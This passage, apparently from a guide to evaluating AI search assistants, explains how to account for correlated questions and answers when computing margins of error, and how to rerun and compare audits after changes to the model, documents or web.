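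Related questions provide less evidence than independent ones. The 80 questions count as only 16 if they cover 16 events, with five questions about each, and a model that missed an event would get all five wrong. The limit then rises to 17%. *ViAdminShift* gives a limit of 14% for its 80 wards, which is about the limit that 20 independent questions would give.

When many assistants answer the same few questions, their answers may not be independent. Search Engine World reports no invented changes in 195 control answers to just six questions. If the assistants all respond alike to a given question, that result is compatible with a true rate of invented changes as high as 39%. *Stale-Document Poisoning* accounts for this dependence by resampling whole questions, with all their responses, when it calculates a margin of error.

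### Repeating the audit after an update

The evaluator should repeat the audit after any change to the model, system prompt, search tool or document collection, since each can change the results. *FutureBench* recommends rerunning a fixed set of questions, adding a set about more recent events, and scoring the two separately. The fixed set shows what changed in the system, and the newer set makes up for fixed questions that later models have learned in training.

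The web changes between audits even if the assistant doesn't. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) reports that search agents' accuracy varies sharply from day to day, partly because they rely on the short extracts in search results instead of opening the pages. Evaluators can repeat the search run on several days to measure this variation. They can also save the retrieved pages, then give the old pages to the new model to see whether the model or the web caused a difference in results.

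Comparing the two audits question by question keeps auditors from mistaking small changes for progress. Suppose the number of stale answers falls from 8 to 4 out of 80 because six answers became current and two became stale. If each of those eight changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

If the developer replaced the model and the document collection together, the two audits can't show which replacement helped. The evaluator then needs two more runs, one with the old model and the new documents and one with the new model and the old documents.
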